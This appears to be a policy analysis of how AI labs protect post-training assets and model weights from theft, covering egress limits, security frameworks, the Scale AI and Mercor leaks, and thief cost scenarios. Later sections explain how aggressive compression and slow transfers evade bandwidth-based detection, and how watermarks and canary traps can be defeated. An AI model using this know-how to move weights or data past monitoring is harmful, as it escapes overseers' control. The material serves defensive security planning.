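Other jobs read the same files to remove duplicates, train a reward model or measure what each batch of data adds. Researchers also open them, because reading examples is the simplest way to notice that a vendor has delivered bad ones. Each use can leave another copy in a temporary folder or on someone's laptop. RAND's (2024) study of how attackers might steal model weights lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a way around a company's main defences. Such copies are probably more common with datasets, which people handle more casually. Logs can hold similar data. For example, DeepSeek's platform records every command its models issue in training, and such a record is already close to a dataset of agent traces.

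A reward model has to be running during reinforcement learning. OpenRLHF, another open framework, can load it onto GPUs alongside the language model or send answers to a separate scoring service over the network. If the reward model runs on a separate service, an intruder could copy the file or use the service to score answers.

Verifiers and the instructions for grading models usually sit in a code repository with the rest of the training software, and engineers routinely copy repositories to their own machines. By contrast, RAND's second security level for weights requires storing them only on servers, never on laptops. Internal AI tools add a newer risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code might reveal restricted material to employees who lack permission to see it.

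Labelling guides have to leave the lab because contractors need them to do the work. The guides are usually kept on a vendor's platform or in shared documents, along with the prompts, the answers to compare and the contractors' judgements. After the lab receives the finished data, the vendor may still have everything used to make it. When a lab buys a task environment, the builder also keeps the original.

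### How large the files are

A token of English text is about four characters, or 4 bytes. One million preference pairs with 2,000 tokens in each row, counting the prompt and both answers, therefore take

1,000,000 × 2,000 × 4 bytes = 8 GB.

A model's size is its number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A 70-billion-parameter reward model at 2 bytes per parameter takes 140 GB, and a trillion-parameter model at 1 byte per parameter takes 1 TB.

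The table compares these with two other assets, traces and rubrics. The traces are the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek made from R1. The rubrics are 20,000 sets of criteria like those Gunjal and colleagues wrote, at an assumed 100 bytes per criterion. The last two columns show how long it would take to copy each file out of a network at two hypothetical speeds.

| Asset | Size | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at 0.1 MB per second |
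|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, 150,000 criteria | 15 MB | 15 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Preference dataset, 1 million pairs | 8 GB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Reasoning traces, 4.3 billion tokens | 17 GB | 4.8 hours | 2 days |
| Reward model, 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 1.6 days | 16 days |
| Final weights, 1 trillion parameters | 1 TB | 12 days | 116 days |

The final weights are 125 times as large as the preference dataset. Compression increases that ratio, because ordinary software can shrink text to perhaps a third of its size but shrinks weights much less.

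Even part of a dataset is useful to a thief. A tenth of the million pairs, which might give most of the gain by the formula of Aouad and colleagues, would be only 0.8 GB. A file of 1,000 traces, like the one Muennighoff and colleagues used, would take 20 MB at 5,000 tokens each. But a tenth of a weights file is not a working model. A lab that notices a theft halfway through and cuts the connection has probably saved its weights but lost a useful amount of its data.

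Some reward models are smaller than the one in the table. Several that Malik and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB at 2 bytes each, about the same size as the R1 traces.

Task environments can be larger than the other text-based assets, because each may include a packaged copy of an operating system and its software. A thousand packages of 2 GB each, another invented figure, would take up 2 TB, more than the final weights. Most of that would be public software that anyone can download. The private part, made up of the task descriptions, tests and any fictional company records, may be no larger than a file of rubrics.

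The size of these files does little to stop someone from carrying them out on a portable drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, so a lab also has to control who can plug in a drive and what they can copy to it.

### Why limits on outgoing data protect weights best

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under a standard called ASL-3. Most of the more than 100 new controls are established practice at other security-conscious companies. Anthropic considers a limit on how fast data can flow out of the computing environments that hold model weights to be more unusual.

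The limit helps protect the weights because they are so large. Anthropic explains in its public summary that an attacker sending out a file that large has to use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block. The company expects eventually to set the limits so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had otherwise compromised its systems. In May 2025 it called the controls preliminary and gave no figure for the limit.

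At 0.1 MB per second, the lab in the table would have nearly four months to notice someone sending out its final weights, but less than a day if they were sending out a million preference pairs. Those pairs take up eight gigabytes, an unremarkable amount for a company that moves software, videos and documents all day. An attacker might spread the transfer over a week and stay within ordinary traffic.

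To make the preference file as slow to steal as the weights, the lab would have to lower its limit 125-fold, to 0.8 kB per second, or about 69 MB a day for everything leaving the environment. That might be enough for an isolated system that only stores finished weights, but probably not for a research cluster, whose staff constantly send out results, charts, logs and code.

The boundary may also be in the wrong place to protect preference data, because Anthropic's limits apply to the environments where weights reside. A reward model that runs beside the language model during training is likely to be inside such an environment, and its size gives it some further protection. But copies of a preference dataset may exist elsewhere in the company and at the vendor that collected it, and data leaving the vendor's servers never crosses the lab's boundary.

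An attacker who can use a reward model's scoring service could label preference pairs or train a substitute reward model without taking the original. A limit on outgoing data would not stop this, because the answers travel into the lab's network and only the scores need to leave. Scores for 100,000 answers take 0.4 MB at 4 bytes each. The attacker would need continuing access, however, which gives the lab more chances to notice.

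Access controls carry over better from weights to datasets. Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. A lab could require the same of anyone exporting a complete dataset.

Requiring approval every time someone reads the data would be much harder to sustain. RAND argues for concentrating on weights partly because most people who use them don't need to read the file freely, so a lab can put them behind software that resists copying. A lab can protect a reward model the same way, since a researcher can send in an answer and get a score. Preference data is different because someone has to read the answers to find out whether the labels are any good. A lab could let researchers read samples on a server and block bulk downloads, but a determined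 insider could still copy many examples over time.

### What the published security frameworks cover

Securing AI Model Weights, the 2024 RAND report, draws on interviews with 32 experts and describes 38 ways of attacking a lab. It leaves training data, source code and model architecture out of scope. One reason it gives is that training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the lab does not have exclusive control over it. That argument suits pretraining text better than preference data, which a lab commissions for its own use and a competitor can't find on the web. But the lab may still lack exclusive control over preference data, because its vendor has a copy.

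The companion report from July 2026 covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to attack, six of them new. They kept the five levels of attacker from the 2024 report and matched each to a level of protection. Each level of protection includes the ones below it and builds on the measures for protecting weights.

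| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of added protection for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key devices |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Access by job role, sharing only with teams that need the material, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices for AI research, controls on copying text and capturing screens |
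| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Separate encryption for each compartment, approval by two people, copies marked so that a leak can be traced |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's resources | Isolated buildings, vetted staff, no remote work |

The central idea is to keep secrets in compartments. In an example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a data researcher wants to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data mixtures. At level 3, someone from the recipe's compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer. At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and the copy carries a mark that identifies the recipient. At level 5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. An attacker who takes over the researcher's account gets less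 at each higher level.

These measures could also protect preference data, at least inside a lab. Separate teams could keep the medical comparisons, coding tests and safety rubrics under different keys, so that one stolen password would not open all of them. The final training job has to bring the data together, but level 3 already includes combining sensitive material only when a job needs it.

Methods for collecting preferences and for training verifiers count as insights, and the report includes verifier training among its examples. The resulting preference labels do not count, because the definition excludes "raw datasets". One could argue that a carefully filtered set of expert judgements is no longer raw. A lab could reasonably apply the insight levels to such a set, but the framework does not include instructions to do so.

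Rubrics are harder to classify because a rubric for grading answers about treating a patient with acidic blood, for example, is both a few lines of data and know-how for judging those answers. Labelling guides are even closer to know-how. The table gives a reasonable reading of what each framework covers.

| Asset | RAND 2024 | RAND 2026 | Anthropic's ASL-3 in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
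| Reward model | Covered if the lab considers its weights critical | File excluded, training method covered | Not named among the assets |
| Preference data and traces | Excluded | Files excluded, methods covered | Left to the wider security programme |
| Rubrics, graders and labelling guides | Excluded | Probably covered as know-how | Left to the wider security programme |

The entry for reward models in the last column is the least certain. Anthropic defines model weights as the trained numbers that embody its AI's intelligence and capabilities. A reward model built from Claude would arguably fit that description, since most of its numbers would come from Claude. But the standard exists to stop people from misusing a model without safeguards, especially to make weapons, and a model that only returns scores would help little with that. Anthropic could reasonably protect a reward model less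 strongly, unless a thief could restore its ability to write text.

Anthropic says that its wider security programme also protects intellectual property other than weights, but it gives no details for each kind. It requires outside companies that host its models to maintain equivalent security, but this requirement doesn't seem to cover companies that only write preference data. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also concentrate on the theft of model weights and refer to RAND's 2024 security levels.

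Strong passwords, prompt software updates, staff training and network monitoring still protect the excluded assets, because they cover everything on a company's systems. RAND's 2024 levels also require a lab to review its suppliers' security at level 2, and to hold suppliers to protection in line with its own at level 3. A vendor that works for several labs would then have to satisfy the strictest of them. The frameworks don't specify how strictly a lab should protect a preference file.

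### Scale AI's open documents

The best-known leaks of AI models before 2025 also involved outsiders who had legitimate copies. RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had given them to approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

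Labelling instructions go to many more outsiders than weights do. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which was then working for Google, Meta and xAI, kept project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents. Some were instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential, including material on how it used ChatGPT's answers to improve its own chatbot, then called Bard. Others contained 700 prompts for making xAI's model better at conversation, and examples of good and bad speech for a Meta project. Some documents listed contractors' personal details, and outsiders could edit some of the files.

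Nobody needed to break in. The report did not show that a competitor had copied anything, or that reward models, weights or complete preference datasets were exposed. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems.

The instructions and prompts would have been most useful to a rival deciding what to work on. The 700 prompts could also have served as a small set of training tasks, but the rival would still have needed good answers or a way to grade its own. It could have turned a manual explaining how Google wanted its answers judged into a rubric for a grading model, though a machine-written rubric might have worked nearly as well.

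The mistake was basic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate how feasible each kind of attack was for attackers of different abilities. The weaknesses they thought even amateurs could exploit included badly configured systems, exposed passwords, former employees and compromised software from outside suppliers.

### The breach at Mercor

Compromised software led to the larger incident. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected login credentials from the computers that ran it. The people who discovered the code removed it within hours, but by then it had affected thousands of companies. On 30 March, the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 TB of data from Mercor, which supplied OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

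Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a security incident linked to LiteLLM and said outside investigators were examining it. The company did not answer specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims. The samples the group published appeared to include internal Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that customers' datasets had also leaked were unconfirmed at that point.

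The Next Web (2026) reported on 4 April that the breach might have revealed how labs select data, what instructions they give labellers, and parts of their training strategies. Several labs were investigating what had been exposed, including OpenAI, which had not paused its projects with Mercor.

Much more detailed accounts circulated online, some describing individual labs' rubrics and comparisons, but they need careful handling. One anonymous analysis, *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, says it relies on two small sample files and partial exports from an online database. Such samples can show that Mercor kept certain kinds of records, but not how many of those records the hackers took or whether they were complete enough to train a model.

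The total size of the stolen data also doesn't show whether it included preference pairs. According to court filings and the hackers' own claims, the data includes 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB database and about 3 TB of interview videos and identity documents, which add up to slightly more than the 4 TB that Lapsus$ claimed. But a million preference pairs would take up only 0.2% of that total, so they could be present without visibly changing any of these rounded figures.

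The later lawsuits mostly concern Mercor's contractors. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April. The contractors allege that the breach exposed biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and that Mercor had monitored them improperly. The screenshots could matter to the labs too, because they may show a client's prompt, two answers and the instructions for choosing between them. If so, the monitoring system would have created another copy of the lab's material where the lab might not think to look.

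ChinaTalk reported an alleged asking price of $1 million for non-exclusive use of the data, less than the $1.5 million or more that Mercor pays each day to the contractors who produce its data. If the stolen files covered a substantial share of Mercor's projects, the original labour would have cost many times the asking price.

The cost of making the files is only a rough guide to their value. WIRED said it was unclear whether the exposed data would help a competitor. The training experiments support that doubt, because the value of such files depends heavily on the buyer's own base model, graders and computing power. Some buyers could also get similar material legally, since Mercor sells new tasks openly.

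After a leak, private tests would probably lose their value to the lab fastest. A rival might have trained on them, so the lab could no longer rely on them to compare itself with that rival. It would have to write new tests even without proof that anyone had used the old ones. Labelling guides and rubrics would remain useful to the lab, although a competitor may now know which abilities the lab is trying to improve.

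Mercor's customers responded in different ways. Dina reported in July that the breach had cost Mercor its work for Meta. But Mercor was discussing its $20 billion valuation at the time, so investors evidently expected other labs to keep sending it work. A lab that stays with a large vendor gets experts it would struggle to recruit itself, but the vendor also holds material from several of the lab's rivals, so one successful attack could expose every lab's instructions and labels.

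## Stolen post-training assets compared with stolen final weights

An intruder with limited time inside a lab's network may have to choose between copying the final weights and copying the files used to make them. The weights are worth more to most attackers because they already contain the results of the training and can be used to generate substitutes for much of the data. The main exception is a rival with enough computing power to train its own models, which could keep using some of the data after the stolen model was out of date.

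An entry in the table is "measured" if an open experiment with the same kind of asset produced the result, "inferred" if it follows from such experiments or from how the asset works, and "unknown" if no public evidence supports an estimate. None of the figures comes from an actual theft.

| Asset | Usable at once? | Further computing and staff | Share of the gap recovered | How long the value lasts | Reuse on the next model |
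|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | No, they need fine-tuning (measured) | Little computing, a few engineers (inferred) | 43% to 78% for R1's traces, less against later free data (measured) | Months, until open models reason as well (inferred) | Yes, with a shrinking gain (inferred) |
| Preference data | No, it needs training (measured) | Little for DPO, more for reinforcement learning (inferred) | −8% to 81% for Olmo's pairs (measured) | Unknown | Yes, but the labels fit newer answers less well (inferred) |
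| Reward model | Only for ranking answers (measured) | Little for ranking, much for reinforcement learning (inferred) | 6% to 106% in the Tülu experiment (measured) | Until the thief's model writes answers it misjudges (inferred) | Poor without retraining (inferred) |
| Graders with environments | Only for checking answers (inferred) | Much computing, and engineers to run the environments (inferred) | Unknown alone | Until models solve the tasks easily (inferred) | Yes, while the tasks stay hard (inferred) |
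| Final weights | Yes (measured on open models) | Machines to run the model, a few engineers (inferred) | 100%, by definition (inferred) | Months for a competitor, longer for misuse (inferred) | 65% to 97% on a newer version of the same base (measured) |

The shares can't be used to rank the assets, because they come from different tests and starting points. The shares for preference data and reward models also overstate how well a thief would do, because the models in those experiments had the same base model as the one representing the lab's.

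### The case for weights

RAND (2024) focused on weights because they combine the computing power, training data and better algorithms that make a model expensive. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

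Sella Nevo, who led the study, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief who runs the model privately escapes the lab's monitoring and can fine-tune away its guardrails. A stolen model becomes less useful to a competitor as newer models come out, though Nevo thought the theft might still give an attacker years of advantage. The danger of misuse falls much less, because a model that could help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

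The weights can also replace several of the other assets. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU-hours creating R1's fine-tuning data, which would cost $10,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Someone with R1's weights and a set of problems could produce a similar dataset for roughly that price, then generate more traces for the problems their own model still got wrong. They could also use R1 to grade answers against a rubric.

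Final weights can also be used to teach another model with little compute. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), creating a teacher took an estimated 1,243 GPU-hours, and passing its skill on to a student took about 57. The student's score on the evaluation rose from 7.1 to 14.0, while a model trained by reinforcement learning on slightly more tokens reached 10.2. When each model had five attempts at a problem, however, the student's advantage was too small to be sure of. As the title suggests, a teacher close to the student can be better than a stronger one, so a thief whose base model differs greatly from the lab's might save less compute. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the developers of Qwen 3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation, so the method is practical on a large scale.

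An attacker with a model's final weights can also extract some of its training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted models with only the opening of the chat format, which developers normally introduce in post-training. The models then wrote a request and an answer, often very close to a real training example. The team collected about 930,000 examples from an Olmo 2 model this way and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on them. That model averaged 49.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 50.9 for the same base model trained on the original data. Most of the loss came from instruction-following, where it scored 50.3 compared with 66.2.

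In a second experiment, which used reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 57,000 extracted problems did about as well on four mathematics benchmarks as one trained on the original problems. Both experiments used a Gemini model to clean up the extracted examples, so the stolen weights would not have been enough on their own. A thief who holds the weights can control the conversation format, which users of a closed service usually can't do.

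*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses a model's weights to pick suitable examples from a large public collection of text. Models fine-tuned on those examples sometimes came close to the originals.

Neither method would recover everything. A model is unlikely to reproduce the rejected answers in a preference dataset, and it may never have been given the hidden tests used to score its work. An attacker who recovered the questions used in reinforcement learning would still lack the software environment in which the model was trained.

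Banerjee is more doubtful about the value of stolen weights in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he calls a hastily written overview. He points out that a thief would struggle to undercut the original developer's prices, and that the weights reveal the architecture but little else about how to build a model. If open models are only a couple of months behind, a buyer has little reason to pay $100 million for a stolen model. He sees more value in an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research.

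Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also reduce the cost of reproducing an old model, by about fourfold a year according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). At that rate, the $78 million reported for GPT-4 would fall to about $5 million after two years.

### The case for know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen technique can be worth more than any single model. Weights provide "immediate, deployable capability", while know-how provides a "generative advantage" because a developer can apply it to every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. Someone who had stolen it before publication could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, though the theft would not have given them a working model.

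This advantage depends on whether the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to carry out the training recipe. A thief without them could still sell the recipe, or use part of it to fix one weakness in a model.

The argument extends only partly to data. OpenAI's 33,000 ranked prompts from 2022 would add little to a leading model's training now, because the answers came from much weaker models, but labs still use descendants of the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge the value of know-how using two properties that help explain the difference. These are transferability, which is how easily an asset works with other models, and shelf life, which is how long it gives its owner an advantage. Traces transfer well but go out of date quickly. Reward models transfer poorly, judging by the Tülu experiment. Environments are the closest to know-how, since any sufficiently capable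 model can train in them. Rubrics are partly know-how themselves.

A simple calculation makes the disagreement exact. Suppose stolen weights save a rival W months of work once. A stolen dataset saves v months on the rival's first model, and with each later model it keeps a fraction ρ of its previous value. The total saving from the dataset is

v + vρ + vρ² + … = v / (1 − ρ).

If W is six months and v is three, the dataset is worth more than the weights only if ρ is above one half. If ρ is two-thirds, the dataset saves nine months in total. Nobody has published an estimate of ρ for any of these assets. It might be close to one for several years for a general training method. It must be lower for environments, because labs discard tasks that their models have learned to solve.

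The calculation somewhat understates the value of stolen weights because it assumes that they help only once. A thief could improve a stolen model with more training, much as the Olmo team gained from extending its reinforcement learning. The thief would need problems and a scorer, but could avoid repeating pretraining.

### Moving stolen training to a newer base

Weights are more reusable still if the thief also has the base model they came from. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 3 base model from those of the finished Llama 3 model. The difference represents everything that post-training changed. They then added it to the newer Llama 3.1 base model:

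new model = new base + (old final weights − old base).

The method involves no training. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model averaged about 95% of the finished Llama 3.1 model's scores. A stricter measure is the share of the gap between the new base model and the finished model that the method closes, because it excludes what the new base could already do.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 base | With Llama 3's post-training added | Finished Llama 3 | Finished Llama 3.1 | Share recovered |
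|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 39.0 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 96% |
| API Bank (tool use) | 13.3 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 91% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.8 | 42.2 | 40.6 | 46.7 | 81% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 16.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 66.2 | 67% |

The combined model scores about the same as the finished Llama 3, so the newer base contributed little. The method transferred the old training but not Meta's later improvements, which mattered most in mathematics. At 8 billion parameters, the share on MATH was only 46%.

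Lin and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, got a better result when they moved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's fine-tuning to the Llama 3.1 base. This raised the base model's GPQA score by 10.7 points, to slightly above that of Meta's own finished Llama 3.1 model. Cao and colleagues also found a slight advantage on GPQA at that size.

The two base models have to be closely related. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025), which transfers small add-on modules instead of whole models, describes a similar limit. Its method works when developers continue training an existing base but works less well when they pretrain a new one, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

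A thief would therefore need the lab's old base model and its new one, and someone who could steal the new base could probably steal the new final weights too. The method is more useful against a company that built its product on an open-weight base, because the thief could download both bases and would have to steal only the final weights.

### Two thieves with different resources

Suppose a well-funded lab has a strong open-weight base model, 2,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour and 50 post-training engineers. It is six months behind the victim and plans a reinforcement learning run of one million GPU-hours, which would take three weeks and cost $2 million.

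With the victim's weights, the lab could use the better model internally on the first day. It could also replace much of its planned run with on-policy distillation. If the ratio of 57 to 1,243 GPU-hours held at this scale, distillation would take about 46,000 GPU-hours, or one day on the lab's machines, though this is a large extrapolation from a small experiment. The lab would save $1.9 million, but that matters less than the months of trying out recipes it could skip.

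If the lab instead stole 10,000 tasks with their environments, it would save $2 million to $20 million at the prices in Barber and Denain's interviews, plus the cost of the environments. It would still have to get someone else's software working and run the training. This lab could afford to buy many such tasks, so the theft would mainly save time.

Stealing the weights is the better way to catch up with the victim's current model. Reinforcement learning environments become more attractive if the attacker wants to overtake that model, because a model trained to imitate another tends to stop improving near the other's level, while reinforcement learning in hard environments can take it further. Preference data and a reward model would probably add the least for an attacker that already has a good base model and its own graders.

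A criminal group, by contrast, might have two competent programmers and eight 80 GB GPUs rented for about $11,500 a month, and want a tool for fraud or hacking that will work for a few months.

The group could afford to train on a stolen trace file. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass through R1's 4.3 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 570 GPU-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU. Two passes would take six days on the group's machines and cost about $2,300. Stolen environments would be nearly useless to the group, because training on the scale of R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would take more than two years on the same machines.

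Final weights would give the group the strongest model, but they might not fit on the eight GPUs. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1 TB, and the GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total. Renting 16 would cost about $23,000 a month, and the more the group used the model, the longer it would have to rent them. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a 50-million-token attempt to break into a company would cost $250, and a thousand such attempts would cost $250,000. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that weights become less valuable to thieves when models depend more on computing power at the time of use.

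The group would gain only some months' access to a model better than a free open-weight one, and many groups would probably not find that worth the effort of breaking into a leading lab. They might do better by selling the files to someone with more GPUs.

### Stealing more than one asset

The QED-Nano experiment suggests that traces and environments make up for each other's weaknesses. In it, a teacher's proofs and machine-written marking schemes together closed more than half of the gap on each benchmark. Traces and environments are probably the best pair to steal for a thief who can't get the weights, although the experiment used substitutes for the lab's grader and covered only mathematics.

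Weights and environments should be the most useful pair of assets to steal. The thief's model could practise in the environment while the stolen model scored each token it wrote, and the environment's tests would catch cases where both models were wrong. LMSYS (2026) describes public software for this, an open framework called Miles that trains a student model on a teacher's guidance and the environment's feedback together.

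It is less clear how much the environment's feedback adds once a good teacher is available. *Proximity over Strength* compares training with and without a reward for the outcome three times. Adding the reward raised the student's score from 3.6 to 4.4 in one comparison and from 7.1 to 8.9 in another, but lowered it from 7.3 to 6.8 in the third. The settings differed, so the results do not show when the reward helps. Better tests would probably matter most on problems the teacher often gets wrong.

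A thief who has stolen the weights can use the model to recreate many of the training prompts and answers, so stealing the training data as well adds less than it seems to. The original files would still supply the rejected answers and the hidden tests, and the thief would not have to filter out badly recreated examples. A criminal group would have almost no use for these files.

A thief who stole the base model along with the final weights could also calculate the reward implicit in the tuned weights and use the transfer method that Cao and colleagues tested.

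### The chance of noticing the theft

Limits on outgoing data protect weights because the files are large, but compression weakens that protection. Ordinary compression has to leave a model working immediately, which rules out the most extreme methods. A thief can shrink the weights much further, damaging the model, and then fine-tune it until it works again. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

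The team reports compressing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 16-fold with a loss of only 1.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. A 7-billion-parameter model with much less repair training lost more, with its score dropping from 70.5 to 61.2 at about sevenfold compression. Larger models seemed easier to compress, but the team did not run full tests on the largest ones.

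Their estimate of the risk uses a simple formula. If a theft takes T days and the lab has the same chance p of noticing it each day, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

Their example is a 1.8-trillion-parameter model that takes up 3.6 TB. Its server sends users only text, and the thief can hide about 0.6 GB a day in that traffic, with a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The table applies the same assumptions to two smaller files from the earlier size comparison.

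| Stolen file | Size | Days needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 3.6 TB | 6,000 | 99.8% |
| Final weights, compressed 32-fold | 113 GB | 188 | 17% |
| Reasoning traces, 4.3 billion tokens | 17 GB | 28 | 2.8% |
| One million preference pairs | 8 GB | 13 | 1.3% |

The results depend heavily on the daily chance of detection. At 1% a day, the lab would catch the thief with the compressed weights 85% of the time and the thief with the preference pairs 13% of the time. These figures understate the difference, because datasets are probably subject to looser limits than weights, and a thief can use part of a dataset.

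A lab can make its model's weights harder to compress, but so far only slightly. Brown and colleagues trained a model to have less regular weights, which made it 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also tested a defence that keeps rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, but found ways for a thief to undo much of the rearrangement. Tight limits on outgoing data therefore remain the better protection, and they work best on servers that send out only text.

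### Recognising stolen material afterwards

A watermark can help a lab prove that a set of weights is its own. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a Qwen model by slightly changing selected weights. The message recorded where and when the lab had used that copy, so it could also help investigators find out how the thief got in. Adding the message took a tenth of a second on one GPU, and the team recovered it without errors after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens.

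That is a light test, because a serious thief might fine-tune on billions of tokens, and the team did not try to remove the watermark deliberately. The lab also needs the suspect weights to read the message. It could get them if the thief published the model, but not if the thief ran it on private machines or sold access to it. A student model trained on the stolen model's answers would have different weights, so the watermark would not carry over.

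Banerjee suggests that the lab train its model to respond in an unusual way to a secret phrase, so that it can check any suspected service from outside by entering the phrase. The lab still needs access to the service, and a thief who fine-tuned the model might weaken the response.

A stolen dataset is harder to recognise because the thief never has to show it to anyone, and the lab may only be able to examine a model trained on it. RAND's measures for protecting know-how are a starting point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend marking each recipient's copy of a sensitive file and planting deliberate misinformation, known as canary traps. They propose these methods for documents and other records of techniques, and do not test whether the marks survive when someone trains a model on the files.

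Barbero and colleagues found that their models reproduced many training examples almost exactly, which suggests that some marks would survive. Suppose a lab plants 20 questions in a dataset, each with an answer chosen at random from ten options. A model that had never seen the data would get about two right by chance. It would have about a 1 in 140,000 chance of getting ten or more right, so such a score would be strong evidence that the model had learned from the planted answers. Unlike a watermark in the weights, this test needs only ordinary access to the suspect model.

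Checking for the planted answers might still miss a theft. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples might not remember 20 planted ones, and repeating them would make them easier for the thief to find. The thief could also remove them by rewriting the answers or using only part of the file. If the thief used the data to train a reward model, then used that to train a language model, the planted answers might hardly affect the final model. A stolen set of tests would leave even less text to recognise. The lab could compare the suspect model's results on the stolen tests with its results on new tests of equal difficulty, but only a much worse result on the new tests would be convincing.

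A match would not prove a break-in either. The suspect developer might have bought the same examples from a shared vendor, or picked up the planted answers by querying the lab's finished model. Separate marks for the vendor's copy, the lab's copy and the data used in training would help distinguish these explanations. Marking copies is cheap enough to be worthwhile, but the marks give weaker evidence than a watermark in recovered weights and can't stop a thief from using the data.
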